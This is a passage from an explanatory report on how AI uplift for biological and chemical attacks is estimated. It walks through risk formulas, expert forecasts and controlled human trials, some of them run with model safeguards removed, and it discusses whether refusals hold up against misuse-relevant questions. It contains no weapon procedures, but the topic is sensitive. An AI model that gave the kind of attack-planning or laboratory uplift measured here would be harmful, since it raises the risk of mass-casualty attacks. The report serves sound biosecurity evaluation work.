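*Harm if an attack succeeds* is the average harm across the possible outcomes of a successful attack. Natural epidemics provide plenty of data on how many people a disease may kill once it is spreading widely. Whether a pathogen released in an attack would spread at all is much less certain, and Righetti found no public estimate of how likely that is.

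### A plot with four stages

Suppose that ten people a year attempt an attack, and that the chances of passing its four stages are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Each attempt has a 0.0004 chance of success, so ten attempts a year produce 0.004 successes, or one every 250 years on average. If a success kills 500 people, the expected harm is two deaths a year. In practice, nearly every year would have no deaths, and a rare year would have 500.

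A chatbot could change these numbers in several ways.

| What changes | Attempts a year | Chance of passing each stage | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.004 |
| The first chance doubles | 10 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.008 |
| The first two chances double | 10 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.016 |
| All four chances double | 10 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.064 |
| The first chance doubles and five more people try | 15 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.012 |
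| The same, but monitoring stops a third of them | 10 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.008 |

Doubling the chance of success at the planning stage doubles the expected harm, even if the later stages are as hard as before. Physical obstacles at those later stages keep the total small, but help with planning still increases it unless one of the stages is impossible for the people who receive the help.

Trained people have less to gain from a chatbot. If their chance of passing the first stage is already 0.9, a chatbot that raises it to 0.99 increases their successes by only 10%, and a perfect one would increase them by 11%.

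The effects of help at different stages multiply, so a chatbot that is modestly useful at every stage may be more dangerous than one that is very useful at only one. Raising each of the four chances by half would make success about five times as likely (1.5⁴), while tripling just one of them would make it three times as likely.

Expected harm also rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Righetti estimated expected deaths if people with a science degree became more capable, more willing to try, or both. When he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. Both changes together took them above 100,000. The two changes may well occur together, since people are more likely to attempt something when they think they can do it.

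Expected harm also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates from case studies and a survey that, of those who put in a month of work, about a third would carry on for three months and only 8% for a year. A chatbot that helps only the most patient beginners would therefore help very few people. One that gets beginners past their early failures could have a larger effect, partly by keeping them from giving up.

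Monitoring works in the opposite direction by stopping some attempts. In the table's last row, the company stops as many attempts as the chatbot attracted, yet the risk is still double its original level because the remaining people plan better. The company would have to stop ten of the fifteen attempts to return the risk to that level.

### Where the multiplication misleads

The table treats the stages as independent, but the same person has to pass all of them, and someone who is good at one is often good at the next. Suppose 10 of 100 plotters can write a sound plan and 10 can do the laboratory work. If the two abilities are unrelated, one plotter on average has both, but if the same ten people have both, ten succeed, and multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of ten.

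Now a chatbot helps another ten plotters write a sound plan. If everyone who could do the laboratory work could already plan, the ten newcomers all fail in the laboratory and the number of successes doesn't change. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages would wrongly predict that successes double. Ignoring the connection between stages can therefore make the total risk look too small and the added risk look too large. This seems a realistic worry, because the people who most need a chatbot to explain a paper would probably also struggle in the laboratory.

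Analysts can reduce the problem by estimating each chance only for people who have passed the earlier stages, and by treating beginners and trained people separately. Righetti takes the second approach, giving separate figures for biologists with doctorates, people with science degrees, and everyone else. Some of the problem remains, because a chatbot that helps less able people through one stage lowers the average ability of those who reach the next. Righetti openly assumes that this roughly cancels out the chatbot's help with the practical side of an attack, but that is a guess.

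Reporting only a ratio can also mislead. In the example above, a chatbot that doubles the beginners' chance of passing the first stage adds 0.004 successes a year. Suppose trained people also make two attempts a year, and their chances of passing the successive stages are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. They produce 0.072 successes a year, so raising their first chance by 10%, to 0.99, adds 0.0072. That is nearly twice the risk added by doubling the beginners' chance. A developer that tests only novices could therefore miss most of the harm its model adds.

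An average death toll also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from rare, very large attacks. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and the other kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, and 99.9% of it comes from the worst attack, so a chatbot's help with the other 99 makes almost no difference to expected harm.

Real estimates have the same weakness. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic would kill on average, and most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range fell to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. So much of the expected harm depends on events that nobody has observed in modern times and that a small group may or may not be able to cause.

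### A method worked out on cyber attacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, published the most detailed general procedure for filling in such a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI may attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. It then breaks the attack into steps, gives each step a probability, and multiplies by the damage from a successful attack.

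Once analysts have a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, they take a test with tasks of increasing difficulty and show experts about five of the tasks. For each task, they ask how likely an attacker would be to pass this step with an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The answers link test scores to probabilities, so when a new model comes out, analysts can use its score to look up the probability instead of starting again.

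The experts give a best guess and the lowest and highest values they find plausible. They discuss their answers as a group and may revise them. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges and multiplying them. The result is a range of possible damage with a probability for each part, so someone who later sees the real damage can tell whether the estimate was badly wrong.

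In the cyber cases, SaferAI did not estimate uplift for steps that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time. This shortcut is reasonable because even perfect help at such a step can raise the total by no more than about 18%.

SaferAI intends the method for biological and chemical weapons too, but has worked it through only for cyber attacks, where incidents are frequent and damage is measured in dollars. As a check, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That result is reassuring, although it comes from only one expert. A biologist, however, might have no way of noticing a false figure for the share of would-be attackers who fail in the laboratory, because nobody knows the true one.

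SaferAI acknowledges limits to the method. The analysts did not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although they would expect more people to try as success became more likely. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not variation between attacks, so they probably underestimate the total harm when a few huge events cause most of it. SaferAI recommends modelling those events separately. One attack scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI tried using language models in place of the experts. The models' answers closely followed those of one of two human groups, which could save time but doesn't show that either the models or that group were right.

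### Estimates for biology

Righetti's report comes closest to a full calculation for biological attacks, though it covers only attempts by individuals or groups of up to five to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts the yearly chance at 0.15% without further help from AI, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

He then supposes that, in a trial, a future AI system helps ten more in every hundred people with science degrees make a known virus in a laboratory, and that a panel of judges rates the attack plans it helps such people write as satisfactory. With no extra safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000.

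The number of people able to carry out the work rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are individually less likely to attempt such an attack than trained biologists. He also assumes that people without doctorates would become twice as likely to try if they knew that AI could help them. There is no direct evidence for that assumption, and a rough calculation with his central values suggests that the risk after uplift would be about 40% lower without it. His ranges for the risk are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before uplift and from 0.15% to 13% after it.

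The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked people to estimate the risk directly instead of using the formula. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026.

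| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No particular result | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a specified live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean one additional epidemic about every 83 years. Each would kill at least 100,000 people, so the increase would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But the 0.3% is what the experts expected for 2028 with whatever AI they thought would exist by then, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points is not all of AI's contribution.

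The two middle rows of the table are hard to reconcile. A good score on a written test is at most a sign that a model could help people in a laboratory, while the other scenario assumes that it has already helped half of the non-experts succeed. One would expect the second scenario to be more alarming, yet its median was slightly lower. The difference may only be noise. The experts may also have thought that a model with such good scores would help trained virologists, which a figure about non-experts would not capture. But the lower median does suggest that they were giving overall impressions rather than working through each stage.

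The experts thought that nearly all of the added risk would disappear in the scenario with safeguards. That scenario assumed that governments would ban open-weight releases of the most advanced models, that developers would protect those models against attempts to get round their refusals, and that major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to check both their customers and the orders. The first condition does not hold today, and several open-weight models outscore experts on a version of the same virology test. The 0.4% estimate is therefore weak evidence of how safe current safeguards make the world.

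### How far expert judgement can go

Nobody can check these forecasts directly within a reasonable time. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would be an 86% chance of getting through fifty years without such an epidemic. At 1.5% a year, the chance would still be 47%. Fifty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and by then the AI models would be long out of use. In cyber security, by contrast, a forecast of ten times the damage would look wrong within a year or two if the damage hardly changed.

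Researchers can still check forecasts of things that happen sooner, and the results so far are not encouraging. Most participants in the institute's study thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much such models would help beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial with novices in mid-2025. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to chatbots would complete the core tasks, but about 5% did. Virologists expected 40%, and superforecasters, who came closest, expected 16%. These groups were small, so the order could be partly luck.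 If it is real, laboratory experience may make it harder to predict how badly beginners will do.

That result helps in judging whose estimates to believe. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally thought biological catastrophes less likely than biorisk specialists did. A group's accuracy about one trial is only modest evidence that it is also right about catastrophes, which depend on motives, policing and epidemiology as well as skill.

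When Parry and colleagues asked 77 respondents about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, after o3 had matched the top virologists on the test, the median was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% a year forecast for AI that could do this. These were different respondents, some of whom may not have known about o3, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. Even so, people seem to find a high test score more frightening when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it. Perhaps they imagine that a model able to pass will be able to do much else, and then see that it can't.

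The forecasts behind the median also varied widely. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have converged because they had learned something, or only because they didn't want to stand out.

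Asking several experts doesn't remove shared uncertainty. Righetti had six specialists and five superforecasters review his model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own rise from 0.15% to 1%. But they had read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates, so some of the agreement is probably anchoring. Some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. Their typical range also widened from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

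Expert judgement is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute size. If an expert overestimates tenfold how many people want to start an epidemic, their estimates of the risk with and without AI will both be ten times too high, but the error won't change the ratio between them. Parry and colleagues' respondents thought that if a future trial found five times as many novices succeeding with AI as without it, the risk of an outbreak would roughly double. A doubling rather than a fivefold increase makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk to begin with. The predicted doubling can be taken seriously even if nobody knows whether the risk would start at 0.3% or 0.005%.

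But a decision about safeguards also depends on the total. Doubling a risk of 0.3% a year could justify considerable inconvenience to biologists, much more than doubling a risk of 0.005% would. Better estimates of the total will require better evidence on the individual terms. Of the terms Righetti rates as poorly known, success in the laboratory is the one researchers can measure with volunteers and harmless materials.

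## What have controlled trials in biology found?

Researchers measure laboratory success and other kinds of uplift from AI much as doctors test a medicine. They recruit similar people and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. Both groups attempt the same task. Experts who don't know which group produced the work then score it, or an instrument does. If the AI group does better by more than luck would explain, the AI probably helped.

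Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot a lot may differ from people who don't. AISI observed that novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but those novices may also have been keener or more able. Random assignment spreads keen and able people roughly evenly across the two groups, and more evenly as the groups get larger.

Organisers also have to decide whether the AI may refuse. Trials with its safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could get from it, while trials with them removed measure what somebody could get if the safeguards failed. The two can give different results for the same model.

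### Early trials of planning

RAND and OpenAI published the first two trials with an internet baseline in January 2024. In both, participants planned a biological attack on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical 2024 review, describes both trials. RAND randomly assigned 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The groups with a language model did not score significantly higher. RAND did not say which models it had used, and some participants lost time to model refusals.

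OpenAI recruited 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half students, and gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, doctorate holders with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that differences this large could easily arise by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect.

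The review also lists a trial of Claude 3 that Anthropic reported in 2024. Anthropic found "minor uplift" but did not say how many people took part. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three trials, so they were not fully independent of one another.

The review concluded from this evidence that the chatbots of the time added little risk. It fairly criticized the MIT classroom exercise for having no comparison group, but it treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence of little difference, which trials of this size could not establish. OpenAI's four gains all pointed in the same direction. Four of the review's thirteen authors worked for companies that build language models, though most of the others were academics or policy researchers with no such stake.

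### Planning with newer models

Anthropic's later trials had a different result. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists in biological defence graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Participants with a Claude 4 model, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

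The groups were small, with eight to ten people each, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte was the grader, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024, so largely the same organisation may have judged plans in both the earlier trials and this one. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found no comparable trial by six other developers, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial eighteen months before.

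With so few people, one gifted or careless participant can noticeably change a group's average. A large difference in scores is still informative, because luck rarely produces one. The reason this result differed from RAND's is less clear. Anthropic attributes the difference to improvements in models between 2023 and 2025, which is plausible. But some of it may come from the trials' designs, because Anthropic's participants used a model that did not refuse, while RAND's had to deal with refusals, and the two trials had different tasks and marking schemes.

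Anthropic has since tested people with more training. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports a paper-based virology trial in which people with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. The latest published trial of this kind seems to be the one for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

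A plan can score well and still be useless. A bread recipe with nineteen correct steps out of twenty would score 95%, but if the missing step is adding the yeast, the loaf won't rise. Anthropic's count of critical errors is therefore more informative than the average score. Even a fall from six critical errors to two may not change the outcome if either of the remaining two is enough to ruin the attempt.

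So the review's conclusion about planning no longer holds for current models. It also conflicts with AISI's finding that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. But the published trials suggest that, up to early 2026, AI usually didn't help enough to remove the last serious mistake from a plan.

### Questions answered at a computer

Planning trials depend on graders' opinions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio mostly avoided this by using questions with known answers. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, they recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. These ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI,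 so that each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could write code. The organisers assigned each of them to work either with or without AI, usually on one long task.

The participants attempted eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The others searched the web with AI summaries switched off. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because this range of values that fit the data reasonably well lies far above 1.

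The absolute scores were low, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. The ratio of those scores is 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably reflects rounding or an adjustment for differences between people and questions. Many of the questions are too hard even for specialists, so 17% is better than it sounds. Novices with AI outscored experts using the internet on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

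On one of those sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% and experts scored 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but the study also found that models working alone often beat novices who used them. The novices presumably asked poor questions, stopped too early, or overruled correct answers. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

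Of the participants with AI, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, which has been taken as evidence that safeguards do not work. *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the questions were too harmless to provoke a refusal, and that only one task set was clearly sensitive. That seems a good objection, since models with working safeguards would also answer harmless questions.

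The sensitive set may also have understated uplift, because the organisers gave both groups the published paper on which the task was based. Participants without AI therefore didn't have to search for it, and searching is one of the tasks AI helps with most. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which no trial of this kind can avoid because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. A few participants found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one set.

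### Small trials in the laboratory

Amodei and Lentzos and colleagues would both expect AI to improve answers and plans, but they disagree about what happens when a beginner uses laboratory equipment. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biological procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, mainly because almost everyone did well. It took the high success rate as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many people think, but acknowledges that the evidence is weak because the procedures were easy.

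If nearly everyone can do a task without AI, a trial using that task can't show whether AI helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had a milder form of this problem. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common genetic engineering exercise with bacteria over about three days. Five had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1. Los Alamos notes that OpenAI provided the models.

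On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If the AI made no difference and four of the ten were always going to succeed, random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had finished. The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but the successes it lists for that group add up to only two.

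Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. This kept people going and let the researchers watch every stage, but it narrowed the gap between the groups and made it impossible to know how many would have finished alone. The result is equally consistent with uplift and no uplift.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. People found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The later model mostly stopped making this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

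Based on this experience, the Los Alamos team argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where people succeed, get stuck or misunderstand the AI. Such records are valuable, but differences between people are also the best reason to recruit many participants. A detailed description of ten volunteers can't show whether AI raises the success rate from 6% to 12%.

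### Eight weeks with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, so they had some scientific background. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

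Seventy-six people could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. The organisers blocked AI websites and AI search summaries for the first group. In a survey afterwards, four people in that group said they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

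Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. They couldn't ask other people for help. Staff who judged the samples didn't know who had produced them. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

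The main measure, which the organisers registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. The rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
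| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people succeeded with AI and five without. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' success rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, more than doubling it, or having any effect in between.

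People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, which they achieved about six days earlier. Even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending in one group may differ from those who kept attending in the other.

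Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that a clear result on one task could inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI raised the rate. They chose this model after seeing the results, so its estimate is less trustworthy than the measure they had registered in advance.

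The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts well will look better at every later step.

The participants' experience was less favourable to AI than these figures. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them. AI users sent an average of 23 requests a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at keeping cells alive. This doesn't fit AISI's observation very well, but the estimate is too imprecise to contradict it.

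The results also suggest that multiplying the chances of success at separate stages may underestimate the chance of completing them all. Participants could try to produce the virus only after succeeding with the cells, so anyone who passed both the virus task and the DNA task had completed the core sequence. Based on the rates in the table, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have passed both if the abilities were unrelated. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the same few people tended to succeed at both tasks.

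### How a null result can hide an effect

Press coverage of Active Site's trial focused on the lack of a significant difference. But a trial with too few participants can miss a real effect, especially when success is rare. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Suppose that 6% of novices succeed with the internet and that AI truly doubles this to 12%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

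people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventions that a trial should find an effect only 5% of the time if the AI doesn't help, and should detect the effect 80% of the time if it does. For success rates of 6% and 12%, the sum in the square brackets is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so each group needs about 350 people, whereas each of Active Site's groups had about 76.

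The same formula gives about 110 people per group for detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 18%. Detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% takes about 55 per group, because the difference between the groups is larger.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and their trial was large enough to detect a difference of that size. Given the success rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

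The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter. Doubling the number of novices who can do this work could add appreciably to the risk if enough of them wished to do harm.

### Failures that began with bad advice

At first, the results seemed to support Lentzos and colleagues. The AI models could answer hard questions about laboratory work, yet people with access to them failed about as often as people without, presumably because they lacked tacit knowledge. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. It shows that a lack of tacit knowledge was at best an incomplete explanation.

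They concentrated on the DNA task, which had two parts. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. This puzzle can be solved entirely at a computer, so one would expect a language model to help most with it. Participants then had to assemble the pieces by hand.

In the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. It looked as though 44 people had worked out which materials they needed but then failed at the lab work.

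However, many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The participants' notebooks recorded which pieces they used in their last attempt. Based on these records, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, including the four already marked wrong in the original count. Another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded by hand, down from 56 in the original count.

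Of the 44 failures that seemed to happen at the bench, 27 were therefore certain before the participant started the assembly. Excluding those 27 attempts raises the success rate in the manual part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). In the conversations, the AI models had often given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials, but they had not counted how many attempts failed as a result. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

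The recount does not show that 27 more people would have succeeded with better advice, because some would have gone on to make a mistake by hand. The 29 who made the right choices may also have been more careful or more able than the others, in which case 41% overstates how well the rest would have done. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, which is a generous estimate, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. Reliably detecting even a difference of that size would have required about 150 people per group.

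Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. They also found that these models handle badly written questions much better than the models of mid-2025 did. Beginners write many such questions, so this improvement could help them more than a rise in test scores would suggest. The researchers conclude that a new trial might well find greater uplift.

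That is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has tested it on people. Participants given a corrected answer might still fail at the next difficult step. SecureBio also had a known view on the matter. Nine days earlier, Jia, Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse. Still, the notebooks record what people used, and anyone with access to them could check the recount.

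The table of results gives some independent support for this. The organisers had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive, because the task depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. But more than half of those without AI succeeded. Far fewer completed the DNA task, part of which was a puzzle on a screen. At least in this trial, the task that seemed to need the most tacit knowledge stopped fewer people than the DNA task did.

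So the trial doesn't settle Amodei's disagreement with Lentzos and colleagues. Lentzos and colleagues expected people to keep failing in the laboratory even with good advice. Many of the trial's participants had bad advice, so their failures are poor evidence for that claim. Amodei expected the gap to widen as models improve, and a single trial using models from one summer cannot show whether it will.

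### People who already have some training

Nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns beginners, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The planning trials give this idea some support. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy rose more than three times as much for people with doctorates as for students, although neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's participants with doctoral-level training gained a good deal from newer models.

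A trained person also needs less help to become dangerous. Someone who can already keep cells alive and recognise contamination might need only the answer to one difficult design question, the kind of help language models are best at giving. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI makes trained biologists more successful at laboratory work resembling a weapons project.

In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, one of the organisers of Active Site's trial explains why trials with experts are harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students. Success is harder to define when the task is new research with no established procedure for comparison. Expert work that resembles a real weapons project would also need much stricter supervision. Until somebody runs such a trial, developers have to estimate expert uplift from written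 plans, which omit the stage at which the experts' own skill matters most.

Active Site's trial may also differ from real misuse because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a plotter would have to obtain without attracting notice. On the other hand, a plotter could take longer than eight weeks, work on the problem at home, and get help from another person. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI would help people outside them.

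### Reporting and repeating the trials

Readers can judge a trial only if its organisers say what they did. Active Site published its measures, exclusions, changes of plan and statistical methods in unusual detail, whereas some early industry trials did not even report the number of participants. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, is meant to improve reporting. Developers who follow it state what a test measures, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decisions, and the standard includes a short template. Its first version concentrates on automated tests in chemistry and biology, so it does not yet fully cover human trials.

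RAND's *Preliminary Suggestions for Rigorous GPAI Model Evaluations* (2025) gives advice on controlled trials, from design to documentation. It groups the advice by whether a trial's result is correct for its participants, whether it applies to other people and settings, and whether others could repeat the trial. The Los Alamos pilot was weak on the first criterion because experts helped participants in both groups. Active Site's trial was strong on that criterion, but its result is less certain to apply elsewhere, since someone planning an attack would not start with a fully equipped laboratory.

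Timing is a harder problem than reporting. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, and preparing and completing it took four people more than a year of full-time work. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. METR's account therefore proposes a separate series of about two trials a year to check whether the quick automated tests still predict what people can do. Finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than cost. This trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than one well-known biology benchmark cost.

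The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. For an open-weight model, a trial that finishes after the release is too late for that.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial with the models of late 2026, so the laboratory evidence still comes from people working with the models of summer 2025. According to METR, adding another AI model to a trial costs little once the organisers have recruited participants. A trial that compared novices using the internet, the models of 2025 and current models could show directly whether the corrected advice makes them more successful.

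## What is known about chemistry in particular?

Researchers have run far fewer human trials in chemistry than in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in July 2026, lists ten earlier studies in which people used AI models for weapons-related tasks or graded the models' answers. Nine were entirely or mainly about biology. The tenth, a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2024, combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, so we can learn little from it about chemistry alone. All the laboratory trials on the list were in biology.

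Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had prioritised biology because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches, whereas other weapons have more local effects. It also thinks some material obstacles in biology have shrunk, because custom DNA costs less, suppliers sell standardised kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. It describes the danger as improbable but very severe, and says its staff disagree about how large it is.

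These are good reasons for testing biology first, but they don't show that the chemical risk is small. The potential for biological agents to spread matters for the worst case, but more than four-fifths of the attacks in Binder's data involved chemical agents. Falling material obstacles make biology more dangerous than it used to be, but not necessarily more dangerous than chemistry.

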